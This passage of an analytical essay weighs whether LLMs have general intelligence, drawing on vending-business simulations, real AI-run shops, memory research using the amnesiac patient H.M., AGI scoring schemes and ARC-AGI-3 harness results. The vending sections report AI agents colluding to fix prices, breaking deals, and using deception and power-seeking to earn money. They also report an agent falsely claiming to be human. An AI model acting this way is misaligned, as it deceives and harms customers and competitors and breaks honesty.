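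They also report that the models were worse at primary-school sums than at competition mathematics, which they consider a significant difference from human intelligence. But the answer to a sum was a number, while the answer to a competition problem was usually a long worked solution. For most of the words they had to predict, the models could already see several lines of the solution written by a person, which made the prediction much easier.

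The Survival Game measures search efficiency, specifically how near the top of its list a system puts one known answer. Survival also depends on how much harm each failure does. Someone looking for food who tries nine harmless roots before finding a good one has done better than someone whose first root is deadly. People can also learn from a bad root which others to avoid, whereas the systems in these experiments ranked every answer before the first "attempt" and could not learn from a failure.

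### Long tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes another measure that sounds as if it concerns survival, called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a 12-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, though the model itself might finish in 20 minutes.

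The time horizon measures how large a task a model can complete, not how long it can keep itself going. Each task has a definite end, someone else supplies the computer and the electricity, and a mistake in one task does no harm in the next. In running a shop, by contrast, most jobs take only a few minutes, but they never end, and a bad order in March can leave the owner unable to pay the rent in June.

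Over a long period, an agent's ability to recover from mistakes matters a great deal. An agent with a 1% chance of a serious mistake each day would have about a 2.6% chance of getting through a year without one. If it could recover from 95% of them, its chance of getting through the year without lasting damage would be about 83%. An agent that couldn't recover would have to average only one serious mistake every 2,000 days to do as well.

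### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, the company that tested models on delivering butter, has also tested whether they can keep a small business going. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulation in which an AI agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and send instructions for restocking the machine. Simulated customers buy less when prices are too high, and their purchases vary with the weather and the day of the week.

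A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Whenever the model stops using its tools, the simulation prompts it to continue, much as the alarm clock prompts the oracle. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock. Each model had five runs. The table shows four of the nine models and the one person who tried the task.

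| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

The person had no previous knowledge of the task and worked at it for five hours. One run is not enough to measure how much human results vary, although the person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they tried. Staying solvent was not much of an achievement, because an agent that did nothing could have paid the fee for 250 days, longer than the 222 days reached by o3-mini, the longest-lasting model.

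The runs usually went wrong in the same way. A supplier gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock that morning before the goods had arrived, which produced an error. A person would have waited or checked again later, but the models often concluded that something terrible had happened. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second's notice of legal action over goods that had already arrived. In another run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing its commands as ordinary sentences, which had no effect.

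Recovery was rare but possible. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up and began writing a story about its own despair. Much later, it worked out from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived after it tried to restock, and it started selling again.

Better equipment would not have prevented these failures, since the tools worked and waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. The models' limited working memory doesn't explain them either, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. An agent that treats a wrong belief as certain and bases all its later actions on it will have trouble in almost any business. This is a weakness in handling new situations, and the parity argument doesn't excuse it.

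When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, so that the agent could no longer go broke by waiting, GPT-4o mini did not sell more and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. Supporters of autopoiesis might welcome this result, but five runs of a small model are not much evidence, and a higher fee of $5 ended every run within 100 days.

### Later results and dishonest traders

A harder version simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left at the end of the year, and Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000. That figure is an estimate rather than a measured human score, so it is a weaker comparison than it looks.

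Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test this summer in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. This is about 18% of the human estimate, but nearby competitors probably reduce a machine's earnings. The average also suggests that runs no longer regularly collapse in the first few weeks, as they did in early 2025.

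The models in this competition could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Such behaviour makes the scores harder to interpret. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Anthropic models had used deception and sought power to make more money. It found no such behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8, which still fixed prices but did so less. Opus 4.8 also performed worse than its predecessors. If it earned less partly because it was more honest, its lower score is not evidence of lower intelligence.

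A final balance alone can't distinguish between these explanations. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of AI agents running vending businesses, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so it also examines individual sites and how performance changes over time.

### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic put an AI agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator and some baskets. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes roughly the first month, during which the agent lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. For part of two days it claimed to be a person and promised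 to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

Claudius's handling of discounts was more worrying than the blazer incident. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

A later instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the business improved. Claudius now ran on newer models and had better tools, including one that always showed what it had paid for its stock. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. An AI manager helped much less. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of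 customers as it refused, perhaps because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

Employees could still talk the agents into mistakes. Claudius and its manager were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, which American law forbids. Most human shopkeepers have never heard of that law either, so the mistake is understandable. Another is harder to excuse. Claudius accepted without evidence that a whole department had voted for one employee's choice of name for the manager, then announced that the employee himself was the new chief executive.

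Futurism reports that an agent installed outside Anthropic, at the *Wall Street Journal*, started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The journalists were deliberately testing it by trying to get things for free, a level of pressure few new shopkeepers face.

The experiments have grown. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven vending machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, though it did not give their profits. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. It describes the original idea as letting an agent run a business "entirely on its own, with no human input". In the office shop, however, people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Anthropic says they also had to get the agents out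 of difficulties with customers.

Claudius's reliance on people to stack shelves takes little away from its achievement. The agent identified that it needed physical work done and could hire Andon Labs by the hour to do it, as a shop owner with a bad back might hire an assistant. Its reliance on people to stop it from signing an illegal contract takes away more, because it hadn't detected the problem and so had no reason to ask for help. King was just as dependent on other people at Cooper Creek, but he knew that he was starving and went to the people who could feed him.

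## Remembering from one day to the next

Running a shop for months also depends on remembering what happened in it. Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008, lost most of that ability at 27. He had had seizures since he was 10, and drugs could not control them, so in 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both of Molaison's temporal lobes, the regions of the brain behind the temples. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* explains that Scoville had been doing the operation on one side in patients with psychosis and noticed that it reduced seizures in two who also had epilepsy.

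The operation eased H.M.'s seizures but left him with severe anterograde amnesia, meaning he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He could keep something in mind for about 30 seconds. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he could not recognise the hospital staff, find his way to the bathroom, or remember that his favourite uncle had died three years earlier.

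His IQ was above average. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports scores of 116 at age 44 and 112 at age 71 or 72. The average is 100, and about 86% of people score below 116.

H.M. could also still learn some things. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having tried it before. He also learned the layout of his house by walking from room to room. But *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* warns against concluding that motor skills need no memory for facts. H.M. heard the instructions again each time and used them. If no one had repeated them, he would have had the skill without knowing what to do with it.

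Most people would say that H.M. had general intelligence, since he could hold a conversation and reason about a new problem. But an IQ test is a poor measure of what he had lost, because most of its questions take only seconds or minutes. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a man who was studying for a PhD when inflammation damaged both his hippocampi, structures in the temporal lobes that help to form new memories. His verbal IQ afterwards was 116 and his language was normal, but he had to abandon the degree because of his memory problems.

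David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares LLMs with people who have Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. He does not think such deficits rule out general intelligence. This parity argument is stronger here than for echolocation because people with the syndrome lack almost the same ability that LLMs lack.

The comparison between LLMs and H.M. is inexact. An LLM's context window, the text it can take into account at once, may hold several books, far more than anyone can keep in mind for 30 seconds. But H.M. got better with practice, while an LLM in ordinary use does not, because its parameters stay fixed once training ends.

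### Learning first and forgetting later

H.M. had 27 years of learning before his operation. A child who from birth forgot everything after 30 seconds would never learn a language, and probably would not develop general intelligence.

Real cases of early amnesia are milder. In 1997 the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people who had had damage to both hippocampi since birth or childhood. They could not reliably remember the events of the day, but they went to ordinary schools, and their literacy and factual knowledge were low average to average. So people can apparently get an education without remembering the lessons, as long as they retain some of what they learned.

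An LLM is more like H.M. than like the imagined child, because it learns an enormous amount in training and then stops learning. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in AI, argues that explicit memory, the kind H.M. lost, is the cornerstone of AGI. According to the paper, LLMs have only implicit memory, in which an input triggers a learned response, as with a habit. H.M.'s history partly supports the paper's argument, since he may well have needed explicit memory to become generally intelligent, but he did not need to keep forming new explicit memories to remain so.

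### Ten domains at ten per cent each

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring scheme in *A Definition of AGI* quantifies such a loss. It is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy. Dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning are above them, and at the top is *g*, the part that scores on different tests share. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the scheme drops six physical or sensory abilities from a list of 16 broad ones and makes ten domains out of the rest, with separate domains for storing and retrieving long-term memories.

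Each domain counts for 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. The storage questions include naming someone the system met yesterday and laying out a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Retrieval covers how fluently and accurately a system recalls what it knows.

The table shows the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, and rough upper limits for two people. One has profound amnesia that affects only memory storage. The other is blind and deaf, reads Braille, and loses the points for the two sensory domains and for the parts of working memory that use pictures, sounds or a combination of senses.

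| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Person with amnesia | Blind and deaf person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 10% | 2% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
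| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **90%** | **72%** |

The two people would probably score lower in practice. H.M. could hardly have answered the questions about a long film that count towards the working memory score, and several of the speed tests need sight or hearing. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's leading model, so its 57% describes the state of AI in 2025.

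With equal weights, the person with amnesia scores 18 points higher than the person who is blind and deaf, which is hard to accept. Helen Keller earned a university degree and wrote books, while the PhD student had to give up his studies. Hendrycks and colleagues say they left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors. By the same reasoning, they should not deduct points from Keller for being unable to see a picture.

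The scheme also works poorly as a list of requirements. If general intelligence required a score of 100%, neither person would have it. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that people can be intelligent without matching the well-educated adult used as the standard, but the same would then apply to machines. They also warn that a system could score 90% in total with no ability to store new memories, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

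### Other ways to weight memory

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results so that strengths cannot make up for a zero. One of its methods is the geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. Within working memory, GPT-5 earned all the marks for text, half for combining senses, a quarter for pictures and none for sound. Its ordinary weighted average is 40%, but its weighted geometric mean is 3.2%. With a score of zero for sound, the geometric mean would be zero, so the calculation must have used a very small number instead.

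Suppose the same kind of mean combined all ten domains, with 0.0001% standing in for zero. The person with amnesia would score about 25% and the blind and deaf person about 5%. Using 0.01% instead would raise the first score to 40%, and using a true zero would make both scores zero. A total that depends this much on an arbitrary substitute for zero is not a good measure of anyone's intelligence.

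In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Brett Reynolds (2025) objects to equal weights for a different reason. He points out that a slow system can still learn over time, whereas a system that stores nothing cannot build on experience and is "missing something constitutive". He proposes weights based partly on how closely each ability correlates with *g* in people, and partly on which abilities others depend on. His sample weights give reasoning 14% but storage only 7%, less than under the original scheme. Although Reynolds starts from the importance of memory, these weights raise the total for GPT-5, which scored zero for storage, from 57% to about 64%.

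Reynolds calls the weights illustrative, but choosing different ones would not solve the problem. Nearly everyone who takes these tests can store new memories, so correlations among their scores cannot show what would happen to someone who couldn't. Similarly, a study of runners at sea level would find that oxygen in the air explained none of the differences in their times.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes another scheme based on the same theory. The scheme assesses memory separately from generality, so H.M. could get full marks for generality. A chatbot with no senses or limbs could get no more than half, because the other half is for sensing and movement.

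### The new employee

Critics who think continual learning is essential usually base their argument on jobs rather than test scores. In a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, argued that new employees are often not much use at first. They become valuable over the following months by learning what their colleagues want, noticing their own mistakes and finding small improvements, while an LLM starts every session from the same point.

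Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each play once and leave. After each attempt, the teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. No student will learn to play that way, however good the notes become.

Two researchers made related arguments in interviews with Patel later that year. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which systems learn from rewards), considers learning from experience central to intelligence. He said that LLMs learn to imitate what people say but don't learn from what happens when they act. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained that users can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. The Algorithmic Bridge's *They die every day* quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who says that LLMs are "unable to learn" and "truly amnesiac".

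A model can learn the rules of an invented game from its prompt and play by them until the session ends, so "unable to learn" is too strong. But it then loses the rules. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and they prefer to measure how fast it learns. Learning quickly isn't enough for a job, though, because a system could master a task in five minutes every morning and have to start again the next day.

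Suppose a newly hired assistant and an LLM both get 70% of their tasks right in the first week, and the assistant's error rate then falls by a tenth every week. In the twelfth week the assistant gets about 91% right, while the LLM, without lasting memory, still gets 70%. If the LLM had started at 90%, it would have been ahead until the twelfth week. Lasting memory matters less to a system that already knows most of what a job requires, as LLMs often do.

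Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues say industry leaders demand "instant learning" of AI when nobody demands it of individual people. They are right that nobody demands it of people, but the employee in Patel's argument takes months to learn the job, so Patel is asking no more of AI than people ordinarily manage.

### Notes, long contexts and databases

A system may be able to remember without changing its parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that an LLM's output depends only on its input, so it retains nothing from one call to the next. Chat programs compensate by sending the model the earlier conversation with each call. When the conversation gets too long, software can summarize it, or store it in a database and fetch the passages that seem relevant.

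Reynolds dismisses such methods because a model that "remembers" a user's preferences through its context window will forget them when someone disables the window. But people also lose the ability to remember when the brain tissue it depends on is removed. Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting new memories after William Scoville removed most of his hippocampus. People with poor memories rely on notes, and a file on a disk is no more foreign to a computer system than its parameters, which are also stored on a disk.

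A better objection is that the substitutes don't work well enough. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "contortions" and say that very long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to work that builds on weeks of experience. An assistant that reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window in 20 working days. After that, the system would have to select what to keep, and a summary made in March may leave out a customer's remark that turns out to matter in June.

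*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats revising beliefs in light of new evidence as a separate requirement from retaining information. For example, if a file records that a client prefers morning meetings and later that she has moved to Tokyo, the system has to realise that the first note may be out of date.

Notes also preserve facts better than skills. H.M. kept the skill of mirror drawing, but someone had to repeat the instructions to him. A model with good notes has the opposite problem, because it has the instructions but has to do the task without any practice. This would be a serious handicap in playing the saxophone and a smaller one in bookkeeping, where people can put most of what they learn into words.

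### The lack of a continuous self

Some critics object that an LLM that starts each conversation afresh has no continuous self. Chen and colleagues do not require a sense of self for general intelligence, and H.M. is a good example in support of their view. He had no continuous record of his life after the operation, but he kept his personality and general knowledge. People can also solve an equation without remembering the previous day.

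A continuous self may be necessary for other things, such as shame. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that shame requires a past that belongs to the one who feels it, and that an external log is not autobiographical memory. It cites a 2024 study by Kovač and colleagues, who found that LLMs' ranking of their values becomes less stable as conversations get longer. That is a reason to be careful about trusting a model's promises, but a person whose values shifted in the same way would be unreliable without being unintelligent.

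Natangelo (2025) proposes a Narrative Continuity Test of whether an LLM remains the same conversational partner over time, and distinguishes it from tests of capability. Two of its five parts, keeping to a goal and correcting one's own mistakes, still affect capability. An assistant that dropped Monday's goal on Tuesday would do poor work whether or not it had a self.

### Memory in 2026

Karpathy's complaint no longer holds for simple facts, since chat programs such as ChatGPT can save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. Learning from experience is harder. The survey of capability gaps, from August 2026, lists persistent memory and learning among the main weaknesses of current AI. The more recent *Agentic Large Language Models* describes memory for agents as an active area of research and says that models should learn how best to condense and store information. Jia,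 Li and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Hippocampus*, describe memory as foundational to how well models reason and adapt.

Other researchers want the model itself to change as it gains experience. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. Each user could have a separate module, so that what the model learned in one office would not leak into another.

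In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model turn a passage into study material for itself and then train on that material. They then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text again. The model answered 33.5% correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47% after training on the study material as well. But as it took in more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is one reason companies don't let their models keep learning. A new employee who forgot earlier clients' names while learning new ones would have trouble keeping the job.

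### Is lasting memory a requirement?

Lasting memory is more plausibly a requirement for general intelligence than a body or the ability to survive. Someone can carry out a system's instructions or pay for its electricity without doing any of its thinking. But if a human colleague has to remember what went wrong last month and explain it to the system every morning, the colleague is doing part of the learning. Learning is also how a system becomes competent in situations its makers did not prepare it for, and almost any definition of general intelligence includes that competence.

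Even so, H.M. shows that a mind can lose most of this ability and still be generally intelligent. A system without lasting memory is better described as less general than as lacking general intelligence. It may cope with any new problem that fits into one session, but not with one that takes a year of gradual improvement. How much generality it loses depends on its prior knowledge, the size of its context window and how well it uses notes.

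Critics could test this by giving a system a real job for three months. It should be free to keep notes, as a new employee would be, and the examiners should compare its work in the last week with its work in the first. An afternoon exam cannot replace this trial, because the PhD student with amnesia might have passed one without being able to complete a doctorate, which takes years.

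## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. The higher score came from a harness that let the model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, so it matters which score is the fair one.

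### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games that the player has never seen. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and in some games can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help.

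The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green meaning "go". The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have without schooling. It includes the ideas that objects persist and can collide, that one thing can be inside another, and that some things pursue goals.

The score depends on how many moves the model makes. For each level, the foundation takes roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished it, divides that by the model's number and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A model that finished the first three levels as efficiently as people and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

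The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The foundation dropped games that didn't meet this standard, but as many as eight of the ten testers could have failed a game it kept. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but a figure well below 100% is plausible because anyone who gets stuck misses the later levels, which count most.

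### Why use human knowledge as the standard?

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, gave his reasons in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Someone can be good at a task because of intelligence, built-in knowledge or practice, and a developer can give a program almost any skill by supplying enough knowledge and practice. To compare how well two learners learn, an examiner has to start them from the same point. People can't unlearn what they were born with, so the practical solution is to use tasks that require only core knowledge. ARC Prize says that if a system has extra knowledge of the task, its score measures "the developer's cleverness".

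Chollet's more basic reason is that any test of generality has to cover some limited range of problems. He concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, but he considers a human frame of reference "necessary" because the human range of abilities is the only one people know how to recognise and judge as general.

Given this concession, a low score shows only that a system learns a certain kind of game less efficiently than people do, not that it lacks general intelligence. The starting points may also be unequal in the other direction. A system that had never learned that objects persist would fail, however quickly it could learn, because it lacked knowledge that every human player has. The benchmark could therefore share some of the bias of French's seagull test. But it is much less open to that criticism than questions about breakfast cereals are, because the games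 mainly test whether a player can cope with something new.

### The scores from March to September

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people, would have scored 6.7%. The best models were therefore failing almost from the start, even though the designers made the first level so easy that random moves occasionally solve it.

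Each model received the same brief instruction to play and win, and had no tools. Its written reply to each turn carried over to the next, so it could leave itself notes. The foundation kept help to a minimum so that scores wouldn't reflect the ingenuity of engineers who build special software, called harnesses, for the games. In its early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% in one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, whose developers had worked with three other games. In another game it scored 0% both ways.

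In July OpenAI complained about the official harness, with which its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to interpret the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

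ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on non-public games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, breaks down the results by how much the model was set to reason before answering. The Provider Adapter is the harness with OpenAI's two features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
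| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The last row suggests that preserved reasoning may not fully explain the gain. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Perhaps the better summary of earlier moves accounts for much of the increase. The adapter changed both the summary and the preservation of reasoning at once, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

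ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies because every model gets the same minimal interface and must choose what to write down. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

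For comparing a model with people, the Provider Adapter comes closer to the human testers' conditions, because they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. With that harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

### Glasses or help with the answers?

The Provider Adapter is like glasses for a short-sighted exam candidate, which help them read the questions but don't give them the answers. The comparison holds because the adapter's features were not designed around these games, and OpenAI also uses them for ordinary work. At the other extreme, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's solutions, which requires no intelligence from the model.

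Sol's results are good evidence that the adapter doesn't supply the answers and that most of Astra's success came from the model itself. If the adapter supplied the answers, a weaker model like Sol should have done nearly as well as Astra. But with the same two features, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

The comparison with glasses still isn't perfect, because eyesight has nothing to do with history, while deciding what to remember is part of learning a game. A player who records every position but forgets what one of the keys does has chosen poorly. The standard harness tests that choice much more severely than the adapter does. Choosing what to remember is a real skill, but people rarely need it in such an extreme form, because nobody erases their thoughts after each move.

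Researchers could test how badly the standard harness handicaps a player by imposing it on people. A relay team could play a game, with a new person making each move after reading the notes of those who came before. If intelligent people scored about 60% this way, Astra's 62.7% would look like a good result. If they did almost as well as people playing normally, Astra's lower score would suggest a weakness in its note-taking.

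Preparing a model for the games in advance would be closer to giving it the answers. ARC Prize thinks this happened, deliberately or not, with earlier versions of the benchmark, which present puzzles to models as grids of digits. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code, though the test had not given it that code. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are designed to differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder. But an outsider can't rule it out by comparing harnesses, because a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would benefit from that practice in both tests.

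### "AGI has arrived"

At a news conference on the day of Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he added "it might be about this model". Jensen Huang went further and said that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, who said it felt like an effort to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

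OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes. Its charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and solving these puzzles is not such work, so Astra's score is at most indirect evidence that the model meets this definition.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But the foundation does not call this proof of AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas the real world is far more complex and open-ended. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*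 (Marcus, 2026) calls the result impressive but expects problems with open-ended tasks. For Marcus, the main unknown is how robustly Astra can build models of new environments.

A supporter of Brockman could accuse the foundation of moving the goalposts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat a remark attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." In its paper, ARC Prize calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target", and it is already planning harder tests.

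The accusation is only partly fair. ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and some tests are informative mainly when people fail them. A written driving exam, for example, can show that a learner isn't ready to drive, but not that they are ready. However, failing such a test counts against a system only if the system itself caused the failure, and the July experiment showed that Sol's low score was partly due to the harness.

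ARC Prize also admits it was wrong to predict that AI systems would need many more moves than people, even in games the systems solved. Astra usually needed fewer. That makes the result stronger evidence than an expected pass would have been.

### Seeing the puzzle or solving it

Researchers had already disputed what failures on earlier ARC puzzles meant. In those puzzles, which aren't games, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For years, people found these puzzles much easier than most AI models did, and many researchers concluded that the models couldn't reason.

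Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that the models couldn't see the puzzles properly. They tested models on three similar sets of visual puzzles, first in the usual way and then in two stages. A model first described each picture in words without seeing the others, so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule. A model then solved the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a simplified version of ARC, OpenAI's GPT-4o improved from 8% to 20%. On another set, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 improved from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o by itself scored 93%.

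The researchers also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to perception. That figure probably overstates the role of perception, because they assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong, and perception comes before reasoning. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, GPT-4o made 39 perception errors and 5 reasoning errors. When it was given descriptions, it made 24 perception errors and 13 reasoning errors. Some of the puzzles it had misread evidently also required reasoning it couldn't do.

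Better presentation doesn't fix most failures on ARC itself. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) combined pictures with text on the 400 puzzles of an official ARC-AGI set. GPT-4o's score rose from 8.25% to 14.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 35% to 42.25%. The models in these two studies are now old, but the methods would work on newer ones.

*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) describes a more balanced way to attribute failures to perception or reasoning in visual tasks in general. Researchers first give a model better visual information and let it reason for itself, then give the model's own visual information to a better reasoner, and count how many failures each change fixes. A failure that either change would fix doesn't have to be attributed to just one cause.

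A model's failure to see something may be partly a failure of thought. *Position: The Systemic Lack of Agency in Visual Reasoning* (2026) classified models' failures on other visual problems by stage. In about 76% of failures, the model never found the clue it needed, and in another 14% it found the clue but treated it as irrelevant. Only about 10% were failures of calculation. If a model can see well but doesn't look for the clue, better vision won't fix the failure.

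ARC-AGI-3 has a similar difference in presentation, since people saw a coloured screen while the models received 4,096 cells as text. Wang and colleagues point out that people find even a small ARC puzzle far harder when it is written as rows of numbers. ARC Prize denied that the text format was holding the models back, citing the game in which the Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. But that harness let the model run code on the record of the game, which may have helped it read the grids as well as plan. Astra's near-perfect score is better evidence that the format is not a major obstacle, at least for Astra.

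### Gibbons, elephants and chimpanzees

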